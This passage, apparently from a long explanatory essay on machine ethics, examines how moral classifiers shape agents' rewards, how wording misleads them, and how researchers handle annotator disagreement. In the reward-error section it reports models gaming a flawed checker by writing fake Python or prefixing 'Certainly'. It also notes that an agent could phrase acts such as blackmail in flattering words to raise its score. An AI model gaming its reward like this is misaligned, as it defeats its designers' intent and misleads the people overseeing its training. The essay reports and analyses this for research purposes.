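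Whether this happens depends on an arbitrary constant in the actor's scores. Adding 3 to both scores makes them 4 and 1, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged. After multiplication, however, the scores are 4 and −1.5, and the probability of shooting is only 0.4%. Two agents with the same original probabilities could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same classifier.

GG-mix has a similar flaw if the task includes penalties, because a penalty of −1 multiplied by a margin of −2 gives a reward of 2. Both problems are inferred from the equations, and the researchers' code may guard against them. Training might correct some of the errors in GG-shaped, since the actor can adjust its own scores, but the reward does little to encourage this when shooting completes the task.

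A weighted average avoids both problems. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses one to steer agents that have already learned to play text games:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_task(a) + α P_ethics(a)

P_task is the agent's own probability of choosing action a, P_ethics is a probability based on the classifiers' scores, and α sets how much weight the classifiers get. Because probabilities are never negative, two unfavorable scores can't combine into a favorable one, and an action that doesn't help with the task can still become more likely if its ethical score is good.

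The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of misconduct, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. They also tested an agent guided by the true labels, which shows how much the classifiers' errors worsened the results. In the violation scores below, an agent that chooses at random scores 100, and lower is better.

| What guides the choice | Game points | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
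| The task only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Task and classifier equally | 15.6 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier only | 11.9 | 50 | 65 |
| True labels only | 13.1 | 30 | 34 |

When guided only by the classifier, the agent still killed more often than it did with the true labels, and deceived almost twice as often. It also earned no more game points than an agent choosing at random, which scored 12.0. These classifiers had trained on scenes from similar games, so with a classifier trained on a children's comic, the agent's behavior would probably differ more from its behavior with the true labels.

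### One action, three descriptions

In the tests of the three text worlds, the program picked one of the action's three descriptions at random each time the agent acted. Al Nahian and colleagues then ran an experiment with fixed descriptions. They used three phrase sets, each with one description of every action, and trained a GG-mix agent on one set at a time. The world, commands, task rewards and classifier stayed the same.

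Researchers tested the agent in Superhero World with three sets of phrases written by a few crowd workers, changing nothing else. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the acts that the researchers had labelled normative. With the third, the classifier reversed the labels of some acts, and the agent mixed normative acts with non-normative ones.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose that getting the information earns a task reward of 1 whether the hero asks the informant or beats the informant. In one phrase set, asking has a margin of 0.5 and beating has a margin of −0.5, so the agent does better by asking. In another set, a worker has described the asking as a demand and the beating as a brave act. If asking now has a margin of −0.2 and beating has a margin of 0.3, the agent learns to beat the informant.

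A small change can reverse a preference because most of the margins are small. The paper lists scores for 36 actions, averaged over their descriptions. The scores are normalised to a common scale on which the two scores don't add up to 1, so the margin is easier to interpret than either score alone.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
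| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rates only five of the 36 actions as non-normative on average: beating the informant and walking north, south, east and west. It also scores avoiding the team meeting higher than joining it, and shooting the robbers higher than prompting them to surrender.

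The researchers notice that workers use charged words more when describing vague actions, such as going, waiting and looking, than when describing shooting robbers. This may be because there is little to say about walking south. A worker asked to describe how a superhero does it has to invent a reason or a mood, which the classifier then scores.

The classifier must have scored all three descriptions of making fun of others as normative, so one worker's phrasing can't explain the action's score. The three normative scores average 0.324 and none is above 0.364, so the lowest is at least 0.244. The highest non-normative score for any of the descriptions is 0.216. Playground World was also the setting the researchers designed to resemble the comic strip most closely.

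The normalised average scores don't fully explain the agent's choices. They rank shooting slightly above prompting a surrender, but with two phrase sets the agent strongly preferred normative acts. The agent learned from the raw scores for particular sentences, which the averages don't show.

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that their labels generally agree with the crowd workers when most of the descriptions are considered. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because nobody asked the workers whether the acts were acceptable. The workers only described the acts, and a classifier trained on a comic strip scored their descriptions. A worker who thought it wrong to shoot a robber might still have written a neutral sentence about it.

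The experiment is also small. It shows that wording alone can change what an agent does, but only in one world with one kind of agent, and three phrase sets are too few to estimate how often wording will cause trouble.

### Why random errors average out and misread phrases don't

The difference between the main tests and the fixed phrase sets follows from a short calculation. Let m be the margin that a faultless classifier would give an act. Suppose that each time the agent acts, the margin changes sign with probability p, whatever the act and its description. The expected margin is

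(1 − p)m + p(−m) = (1 − 2p)m

With p = 0.2, the agent receives 0.6m on average. The signal is weaker but has the right sign as long as p is below 0.5, so an agent that learns from many attempts will still come to prefer the right act, only more slowly. At p = 0.5 there is no signal, and above 0.5 the agent learns the opposite of what its designers intended.

Now suppose the classifier always misreads one particular description. If the act always has that description, the margin is −m on every attempt and so is the average, so further training only strengthens the wrong preference.

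Drawing descriptions at random makes the second case more like the first. If the classifier reads two of the three descriptions correctly and reverses the third, the average is (m + m − m)/3 = m/3, the same as for random flips with p = 1/3. This would explain why GG-mix behaved well in the main test of Superhero World and badly with one fixed set. Random drawing works only if the misread description doesn't outweigh the others. If its margin were −3m, the average would be −m/3 and the agent would learn the wrong choice. Random drawing also can't help with making fun of others, where the classifier got every description wrong.

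GG-shaped benefits less from the random draw of descriptions because it applies the latest score directly to the next choice. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute its inconsistency in Superhero World to this. There, the same act moved up or down the ranking depending on which description was drawn.

A classifier may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The comic-strip classifier seems much more likely to approve a bad act than to condemn a good one, except for walking. If a is the share of bad acts a classifier approves and b is the share of good acts it condemns, the factor becomes 1 − a − b. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this factor in *Rate or Fate?* by corrupting the rewards of a language model learning to write Python programs. The model improved when the factor was positive and got worse when it was negative.

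Even a positive factor can make learning much slower. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) shows how to correct for random flips at a known rate. With rewards of 1 and −1 and the same error rate p for both, the correction divides each observed reward by 1 − 2p. This makes the average right, but the corrected rewards vary more. For a version of Q-learning, the upper limit on the number of samples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)². If the classifier's errors on science fiction were random, its 65% accuracy would mean p = 0.35, and the limit would be about eleven times as high.

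Training results do not always match the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language models trained with automatic rewards, describes one model that scored 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards for only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

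Errors that depend on particular words can do far more damage than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums with decimals and altered the program that checked the answers. When the program reversed rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good as they would have been without the errors. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost nothing, because the models learned to write what looked like Python code and finish with an arbitrary number. When the accepted word was "Certainly", a model put it in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early.

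Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training didn't predict how much damage the errors did. A checker's mistake that few outputs trigger at first becomes common once the model learns to produce outputs that trigger it. A classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of sentences is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave after learning from it. In the three text worlds, the agent could choose actions whose descriptions scored well, but it couldn't write the descriptions. An agent that writes its own could learn to use wording that raises its score.

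### Small edits that mislead a classifier

Moral Stories, the crowd-written collection by Emelin and colleagues, allows a more direct test of wording because each item separates the norm, situation, action and consequence. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) edited several hundred items and gave them to a classifier that classified 99.55% of the originals correctly.

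Some of the edits changed which answer was right by altering only a few words. In one item, a child gives classmates cigarettes, which the edit changes to candy cigarettes. In another, George calls an ambulance after a minor cut from a nail, and the edit makes the nail rusty. Across 188 such edits, accuracy fell to 51.58%.

A score of about 52% means that the classifier changed its answer on roughly half the items, when it should have changed its answer on all of them. That isn't quite guessing, because a classifier that ignored the edits would have kept its old answers and been wrong nearly every time. Some of the failures may come from judging acts by their endings, since the ambulance crew in George's story still seem annoyed although calling them is now reasonable.

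Other edits slanted the wording but were meant to leave the facts alone, so the right answer stayed the same. Accuracy on these 328 items was 71.65%. It was 77.09% when the edit stated a verdict outright, for example that a character "behaves inappropriately", and 59.41% when the edit only implied one. One edit that implied a verdict added "provocatively" and "threateningly" to a description of Murray getting down on the ground and putting out a hand for a cat to sniff.

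Some of the slanted edits do change the facts. One adds that Pauline was trying to help her friend when she called the friend's cookies terrible, and a motive is a legitimate reason to judge an act differently. One person also chose the edits and decided the right answers, and some categories are tiny, such as the 23 items in which an object changed. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the pattern. The classifier was vulnerable to words that carry a judgement, but changing characters' names or genders made no difference.

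This weakness may be worse because Emelin and colleagues told their workers to avoid such words. A classifier that has rarely seen loaded descriptions in training has had little chance to learn to discount them. Fitzgerald points out that an agent could exploit this by describing blackmail as helping a politician to rethink policy.

### Newer models and the narrator's point of view

Small changes to a text affect more capable language models less. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another language model rewrote the dilemmas in various ways, and the four models judged who was at fault. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more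 than chance variation, since the models gave inconsistent answers to 4–13% of the unaltered dilemmas.

Retelling the dilemma in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten dilemmas of all kinds and agreed that every one kept the original conflict. The verdicts were least stable where no one was clearly to blame.

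How the researchers asked the question mattered even more. They compared three sets of instructions that all asked for a verdict and an explanation, but in a different order or a different part of the prompt. The verdicts from any two sets matched only 67.6% of the time. Replacing the comic-strip classifier with one of these models would make the agent less sensitive to a worker's odd choice of adjective, but the designer's instructions would become a new source of error that applies to every act the agent considers.

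Rewording each description several times and averaging the scores would reduce the first kind of error, but not an error that all the rewordings share. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can give steady answers to paraphrases and still change its moral stance when a question contains a negation. Ordinary robustness tests tend to miss this because they seldom compare the positive and negative versions of a question. A test for the pharmacy agent would score both "he pays before leaving" and "he does not leave without paying", and check that the classifier rates both as acceptable.

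## What should be done when workers disagree about what is acceptable?

That test assumes that everyone accepts paying before leaving. The people who label a classifier's training data disagree about many acts. When writers differ on the order of two events, a plot graph can leave the order open. But a classifier normally learns from one label per sentence, so researchers have to turn several answers into one.

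### Throwing out disputed sentences

The simplest remedy is to delete the items workers disagree about. To test the comic-strip classifier in *Learning Norms from Stories*, the researchers had five workers label each sentence from *Plotto* and the science fiction summaries. They deleted *Plotto* sentences with more than one dissenting vote, which left 555 of 900. For science fiction, they deleted sentences with any dissent, which left 445 of 800.

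The classifier's accuracy on these sources therefore leaves out roughly four sentences in ten. If it had matched the majority on only half of the deleted sentences, its accuracy would fall from 74% to about 65% on *Plotto* and from 65% to about 58% on science fiction. Deleting disputed sentences makes the test easier and hides the cases where an agent most needs guidance, even though the agent will still meet disputed acts and the classifier will still score them.

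Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the loss. If workers disagreed only because of random slips, equally likely on any sentence, they would have to slip on about 11% of their answers to account for the loss in the science fiction, and about 27% for the loss in *Plotto*. The labelling procedure was similar for both, so the *Plotto* sentences were probably more divisive.

The question may have caused some of the disagreement, because workers had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. In one *Plotto* sentence, a man heavily in debt forges a friend's name on a note to save himself from ruin. A worker could easily find that both unsurprising and wrong. Where this happens, a clearer question would help more than a better way of counting the answers.

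### Taking a vote

Majority voting keeps every sentence and gives it the most popular label. If each of five workers has a 20% chance of a mistake, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058

The error rate falls from 20% to 5.8%. Under the same assumptions, the two deletion rules give even cleaner labels, but they discard a lot of data.

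| Rule for five votes | Sentences kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 5.8% |
| No more than one dissent | 74% | 0.9% |
| Unanimous | 33% | 0.1% |

None of this helps with a bias that the workers share. Suppose five Americans judge whether a customer in Tokyo may leave a restaurant without tipping. They may all say no, although tipping isn't customary there. If workers all make the same mistake on the same 20% of sentences, a vote of five is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single worker. The unanimity rule raises the share of wrong labels, because it keeps all of those sentences and deletes some of the others.

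### Working out whom to trust

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, where observers may report different things about the same patient and nobody knows the truth.

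The method starts with an estimate of the right answers, for instance the majority vote. It compares each worker's answers with that estimate to work out how often the worker is likely to be wrong. It then estimates the right answers again, giving more weight to the workers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, the right weight for a worker who is correct with probability a is the log-odds:

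weight = log [a / (1 − a)]

Suppose one worker, who is right 90% of the time, says an act is acceptable, and two workers, who are each right 60% of the time, say it isn't. The first worker has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the first worker's answer is chosen. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the workers err independently, that answer has an 80% chance of being right.

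*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) addresses the problem of workers who click through a task for the money. It assumes that on each question a worker either tries and gets the right answer, or doesn't try and answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option. The paper's program, MACE, estimates how often each worker tries. The program's USC/ISI web page, *Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation*, gives the example of ten people who split five to five. A majority vote would need a coin toss, but if one of the people who answered "no" always answers "no", that vote carries no information and can be ignored, leaving five votes to four for "yes".

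On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, majority voting was right 90% of the time and MACE 93%. On questions about the order of events, majority voting was right 93% of the time and MACE 94%. Leaving out the 10% of questions where MACE's answers were least certain raised its accuracy to 95–96% on the first type of question and 97% on the second. These gains are useful but small, because most of the workers were already good.

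Hovy and colleagues warn against simply dismissing the workers who disagree most with the others. Removing them always raises measured agreement, even when their answers were good, and the process has no natural stopping point until only one worker is left.

### When a sincere minority looks careless

Both methods assume that every question has one right answer, which is reasonable when the question is which of two events came first. On a moral question, the program can only judge workers by how well they match the others, so it may treat workers with unusual views as if they weren't paying attention. It would then give their answers less weight on every other question, including those they answer correctly.

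In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this on 150 simulated workers, with about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The two groups held opposite views on some questions, and the workers answered at random some of the time. As the groups disagreed on more questions, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE all kept recovering the majority's view but increasingly got the minority's view wrong. MACE's estimates of how conscientious each worker was correlated with the true values at 0.58.

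Ivey and colleagues propose an alternative, NUTMEG, which works like MACE but allows a different right answer for each group. A minority worker who agrees with the rest of the minority no longer looks careless, and the correlation rises to 0.81. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the researchers generated the data using the same assumption they built into NUTMEG. On real data, NUTMEG helped models predict how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

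NUTMEG also requires data on which group each worker belongs to, and enough answers from each group. With five answers per question, it recovered a minority's view 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of the workers. When the minority made up 10%, fifteen answers per question were not enough to match that rate. Much of this difficulty comes from random sampling. If five workers are drawn at random, there is a 59% chance that none belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the pool. A researcher who wants to know what wheelchair users think about lines in pharmacies should recruit wheelchair users rather than pay for more answers from randomly chosen workers.

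### Evidence that disagreement is sincere

Many researchers now think disagreement about norms is worth keeping. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares moral judgements by people and language models, treats such disagreement as meaningful rather than as simple error, and warns that majority labels can hide minority views.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives good evidence that people can read a dilemma carefully and still disagree about what to do. Three people judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 on what would be best for the person described, but between 0.32 and 0.36 on which action to choose, even though the judges could see the consequences. If the judges had been careless, they would have disagreed about both questions.

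People can also agree that an act is wrong and disagree about why. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022), workers looked at scenes from the *Goofus & Gallant* comic strip without knowing which boy they showed, and described in their own words the social principle that the boy upheld or violated. The researchers removed annotations that conflicted with the comic's portrayal of the behavior as right or wrong, which left 772 of 900. They then sorted the remaining answers into 13 principles, such as politeness, respect, friendliness and patience.

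Other people read descriptions of 13 of these scenes, one for each principle, and chose principles from the list. They picked the recorded principle 13.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% expected from guessing. Their top three choices included it 36.9% of the time. For the scene about cleanliness, none of the 25 people put cleanliness first. When the researchers merged similar principles, leaving eight, the share of correct first choices rose to 23.5%.

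A language model trained on 617 labelled scenes picked the recorded principle from 13 options 32.3% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues report that it outperformed people, but it had been trained on the labels, its input included whether the boy was behaving well or badly, and it was tested on 155 scenes rather than 13. The human scores suggest that there often wasn't one right answer. A boy who lets someone else go first is being polite, patient and respectful, so a worker who chooses "patience" when the recorded principle is "politeness" hasn't made a mistake.

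This matters if an agent is supposed to explain itself or apply a principle to a new case, but less if it only needs to identify pushing in as wrong.

Some disagreement is still noise. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the questions had two possible answers and the inconsistency came from random slips, about 15% of answers would be slips. So 15% dissent may reflect no real difference of opinion, while 40% almost certainly reflects one. Asking the same workers the same question a month later would be a cheap way to tell slips from real disagreement, since people tend to give the same answer again when it reflects their view.

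### Learning the split

The most direct way to keep disagreement is to train a model to predict how people's answers divide. Take the 60–40 split over whether a parent with a feverish child may go to the front of the line. If q is the probability the model gives to "acceptable", training on the majority label minimises −log q, which pushes q towards 1. Training on the split minimises

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

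and this is lowest when q is 0.6. Researchers call the shares *soft labels*.

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) tried this on 32,766 true stories from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had given 626,714 verdicts on who was in the wrong, with a median of eight per story. In one story, the writer says "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesperson and shuts the door. All seven people who gave a verdict said the salesperson was in the wrong. Users disagreed about many of the other stories.

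The researchers scored their models by cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in the formula above, so lower is better. A model that gave all five possible verdicts equal probability would score 1.609, and they estimated that a model that knew the true split of verdicts on every story would score 0.735. Their best model scored 1.043 when trained on majority labels and 1.027 when trained on soft labels. On 10,000 simpler questions, in which Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical of two acts, soft labels improved the score from 0.578 to 0.570, and the best possible score was 0.495. Soft labels closed only 5% to 10% of the gap between the majority-label score and the best possible score. Most of the difficulty was probably in understanding the stories.

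Lourie and colleagues also point out that a prediction of 50% can mean either that the model predicts an even split with high confidence, or that it predicts people will mostly agree but can't predict which way. To distinguish these cases, they had the model predict a range of possible splits instead of a single one. The distinction is useful to an agent because more information can reduce the model's uncertainty about what people think, but won't resolve a disagreement among them.

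However, before workers could contribute to the collection of simpler questions, the researchers screened them with MACE, which scores people by their agreement with others. This screening may have removed some of the disagreement the researchers wanted to measure.

Large language models don't reliably reproduce such splits either. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) put 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum to ten models, asking about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts. The models' verdicts were close to people's where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Prompting them with sets of values that people had mentioned in similar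 dilemmas narrowed the gap considerably. Newer models may do better without such help, but an agent that relied on one of the tested models to detect controversy would often have missed it.

### Predicting each person's answer

A model can also learn how each worker tends to answer. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content, such as care, fairness, loyalty or their opposites. A shared language model scores the possible labels for a tweet, and a small extra layer adjusts the scores for each annotator. In the simplest version, this layer adds a fixed number to each label's score, so an annotator who often sees harm gets a higher score for "harm" on every tweet.

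Without the extra layer, the model's F1 score for predicting individual answers was 62.6 out of 100. The simplest adjustment raised it to 66.8, and a more flexible one raised it to 72.8. The gains were larger for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, on which the annotators had agreed more.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is learnable rather than noise. It can't be purely random, because random slips can't be predicted. But a predictable answer isn't necessarily sincere, since a worker who always clicks the first option is the most predictable of all. Two of the 23 annotators consistently leaned towards the label for no moral content, which could reflect a considered view or a wish to finish quickly. A good system would need to check whether people answered carefully as well as predict their answers.

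The flexible version also did substantially worse when the researchers averaged its 23 predictions into a single label, partly because it had to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen. An agent that needs one answer may therefore be better off with a simpler model.

Results from a 2025 competition were mixed too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 teams' attempts to predict how people would judge irony, sarcasm and two other features of language, none of them moral. For sarcasm, the winning system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 16% of the scale on average, compared with 24% for always predicting the most common rating. For irony, it got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for the same baseline. The winning team found that examples of a person's past answers helped a lot,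 while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Everyone in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system could predict a stranger's views, as a robot in a pharmacy would have to.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Once a model can predict individual answers, its designers can choose whose answers to combine. Xu and Jurgens describe a system called Jury Learning, which predicts how each member of a chosen jury would vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests a related idea, grouping annotators by how often they agree with each other.

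Who is on the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of parents with small children think a feverish child should go first, and 30% of other people do. In a crowd with one parent in ten, 35% approve, so the answer is no. On a jury that is half parents, 55% approve, so the answer is yes. Neither result is more scientific, so someone has to decide whether the people most affected should have a larger say. Parents know what it is like to wait with a sick child, but they also stand to gain from the rule.

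A majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to take the job that day, so this isn't a reason to prefer it to a chosen jury. Choosing the members openly at least lets other people object to the choice.

### What the agent should do

Even if a model describes the disagreement well, the agent still has to choose between joining the line and going to the front. Suppose it is collecting medicine for a feverish child, and 60% of people would accept it going to the front, 40% would condemn that, and 98% would accept it waiting in line.

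If the agent follows the majority, both acts count as acceptable. With a moral reward of 10 for an acceptable act and a penalty of 1 for each step, it will go to the front whenever that saves even one step. The designers could instead multiply 10 by the share who approve minus the share who condemn. Waiting then earns 9.6 and going first earns 2, so the agent goes first only if it saves at least eight steps. This is an advantage of keeping the split, and it requires no further votes. But the agent still doesn't compromise, because it always goes first when the saving is large enough, overriding the 40% who condemn doing so.

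A more cautious agent would avoid any act that a sizeable minority condemns, so its designers must decide how large that minority has to be. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) measures controversy by the minority's share of the verdicts and uses dilemmas with shares of up to 30% to represent lower disagreement, so 30% is a sensible starting point. The number of workers matters as much as the threshold. If everyone accepts an act but 15% of answers are mistakes, at least two of five workers (40%) will condemn it 16% of the time. With twenty workers, the chance that at least 40% will condemn it is only about 0.6%.

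Caution works well when there is a harmless alternative, such as waiting, but it fails when people also condemn the alternative. Suppose the agent notices a customer using someone else's prescription, and half the workers condemn reporting it while the other half condemn keeping quiet. The cautious rule forbids both. Workers should therefore say whether an act is required, merely allowed or forbidden, since the agent is free to do something else only if the act isn't required.

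The cautious rule also lets a prejudiced minority block acts that should be allowed. If a third of workers disapproved of congratulating two men on their engagement, the agent would congratulate other couples but not them, and few people would condemn any single omission. Designers would need to protect some acts regardless of the vote, which means making a moral judgement of their own.

The agent could also ask the people in the line, since it is their time. If they agree to let the agent go first, most of the objection disappears. Asking another random worker would add only one more vote to a split that the designers already know about. Let p be the chance that the people in the line object, B the benefit of going first with their consent, H the harm of going first against their wishes, and c the burden of asking. If they answer honestly and the agent respects the answer, asking is better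 than waiting when (1 − p)B > c, and better than going first without asking when pH > c.

With p = 0.4, B = 10, H = 20 and c = 2, the two sides are 6 and 8, so the agent should ask. If only 2% would object, pH is 0.4 and the agent should go ahead without asking. In an emergency, asking may do more harm than good, and an agent that asks about everything would soon be a nuisance. It also has to ask the people affected, because the owner who sent the robot may be happy for it to push in even if the people in the line are not.

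For the contested acts a pharmacy robot is likely to face, asking seems the best of these options, with waiting as the fallback when there is no time to ask or no clear answer. Language models may need training to ask. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and models choose between patients. It reports that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones, and mentions earlier work in which models were more decisive than people about moral dilemmas.

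A story-trained agent would learn to ask permission only if the stories showed people asking, because Quixote would penalize asking like any other step outside the plot. Workers told to describe a typical visit to a pharmacy have little reason to include such a request.

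## Can selected or machine-written stories replace crowd-written ones?

A researcher who needs stories about asking permission could use the work of professional writers. *Goofus & Gallant*, the comic strip used to train the normative classifier, has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1946 to teach manners. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) offer the strip as an alternative to large collections of text from crowd workers or the web. They argue that crowd workers aren't experts, and that text from websites carries the biases of the people who post there.

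Professional writers build each strip around one lesson, so it contains less irrelevant text than the crowd-written stories about wedding proposals. The strip also shows bad behaviour on purpose, and each action's label depends only on which boy is acting, so nobody has to vote on it.

The corpus adds 819 pictures, from 2001 onwards, to the 1,387 texts used for the earlier classifier. After training on 832 of the texts, the language model BERT labelled 94.1% of the other 555 correctly. A program that detects only whether a sentence sounds positive or negative scored 62.5%, so a positive tone alone doesn't reliably identify good behaviour in the strip.

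The same kind of model did much worse when it was trained and tested only on the texts that come with pictures, labelling 72.9% of them correctly. Calling every act normative would have scored about 59%. Adding the pictures raised the score to 76.8%, a gain of about six test items. The paper doesn't explain why the score on text fell so far. The smaller training set isn't enough to explain it, since the 2019 classifier scored 90.8% after training on about as many sentences. Even if the texts with pictures are harder, that probably wouldn't account for the whole drop, because they make up 59% of the full collection. If the model had got only 73% of them right in the main test, a perfect score on the rest would have given it 84% overall, not 94%. The 94% should be treated with some caution until the cause of the drop is known.

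The collection is also small, and researchers cannot commission more of it. *Highlights* supplied about 60 usable texts a year, so matching the 12,000 items in Moral Stories would take two centuries. The norms are those of American childhood, and a strip for young children is unlikely to cover what to do about a customer with someone else's prescription. The labels are also crude, because each text gets only one even when it describes both good and bad behavior. In one strip a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry." Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, and the researchers report that their model struggles with such cases.

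The labels are consistent because a few editors at the magazine chose them, who act as a very small jury in the sense used in the last section.

### From 150 workers to one language model

An agent can't tell from a label of good or bad which principle is at stake, so the researchers set out to label the principles too. Workers chose them from a fixed list, whereas workers in an earlier project had described them in their own words. To make the list, the researchers took 54 values from a published classification, ran a program to predict which ones appeared in the strips, and kept the 27 that it found. Workers therefore couldn't choose a value that the program had never detected.

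The researchers recruited 150 workers and gave each of them eight strips, so that three workers labeled each of the 400 strips. For every strip, each worker picked the three principles that the boy's action best upheld or violated, and the most frequent choice became the label. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that the principles meant different things to different people and that one act often fitted several. The labels were too scattered for a model to learn from easily.

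The researchers then gave the job to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Their prompts contained only text, so they first hired crowd workers to describe the pictures. The workers wrote simple declarative sentences, much as Li's writers had, and avoided guessing at anyone's feelings. A second worker checked each description. GPT-4o received the description, the strip's own text, the 27 principles with definitions, and a note of whether the boy had behaved well or badly. It had to name the two most fitting principles in order. The researchers asked five times about each strip and kept the most frequent answers.

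Finally, human reviewers marked which of the two principles applied. On a random sample of 100 strips, they accepted at least one principle for 93% and both for 61%.

These figures look far better than a kappa of 0.54, but they come from an easier test. The workers had to pick the same principles independently, while the reviewers only had to approve an answer they were shown. The model also had two tries per strip. The reviewers accepted both principles for 61% of strips and exactly one for 32%, which means they accepted 77% of the individual principles. If each principle independently had a 77% chance of being accepted, at least one would be accepted for about 95% of strips, which is close to the actual 93%.

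Nobody put the workers' labels through the same review, and if several principles fit most strips, those labels might have passed just as easily. Asking GPT-4o five times is like asking one person five times, which removes occasional mistakes but not that person's biases. For example, the researchers think "Gallant does his studying before watching TV" could show either responsibility or compliance, so a model that answers "responsible" every time is more consistent than the workers but no more correct.

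By the researchers' own diagnosis, the switch to GPT-4o probably removed more variety than noise. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs a tidy training target, but the corpus now contains one model's reading of the strips. Keeping all three workers' choices, as methods that learn from disagreement do, would have preserved that variety.

The tidier labels didn't make the principles easy to learn. A classifier trained on them matched GPT-4o's first choice 52.9% of the time and either choice 74.8% of the time. Its F1 score for the first choice was only 19 out of 100. That score apparently weights rare and common principles equally, so the classifier must have missed most of the rare ones. The paper doesn't compare it with a classifier trained on the workers' labels.

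### When workers use chatbots

Crowd workers, like researchers, can have a language model write the stories. They earn money by the task, and a chatbot can write a story in seconds. The collections by Li, Regneri, Modi, Wanzare and Emelin all predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so this problem concerns new collections.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early measurement of how much crowd-written text is machine-written. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to shorten medical abstracts, and recorded their keystrokes. They also trained a detector on summaries that people had written for an older study and on summaries by ChatGPT. It classed 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 33% with a confidence threshold of 98%. It classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything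 as human, which is some evidence that the detector works, though five is a very small sample.

Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they weren't sure how far the result would generalise. But they warned about any writing task whose instructions a worker can paste into a chatbot, and Li's story task is one of these. A chatbot would probably keep to the past tense, repeat the names and use one verb per sentence more reliably than most people, so its stories would pass Li's checks more easily than stories that workers wrote themselves.

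Later estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same short survey about drones on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk of using AI, compared with 8% on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They counted people who admitted using AI as well as those who copied questions and pasted answers. Some of the 84% may have clicked "yes" without reading.

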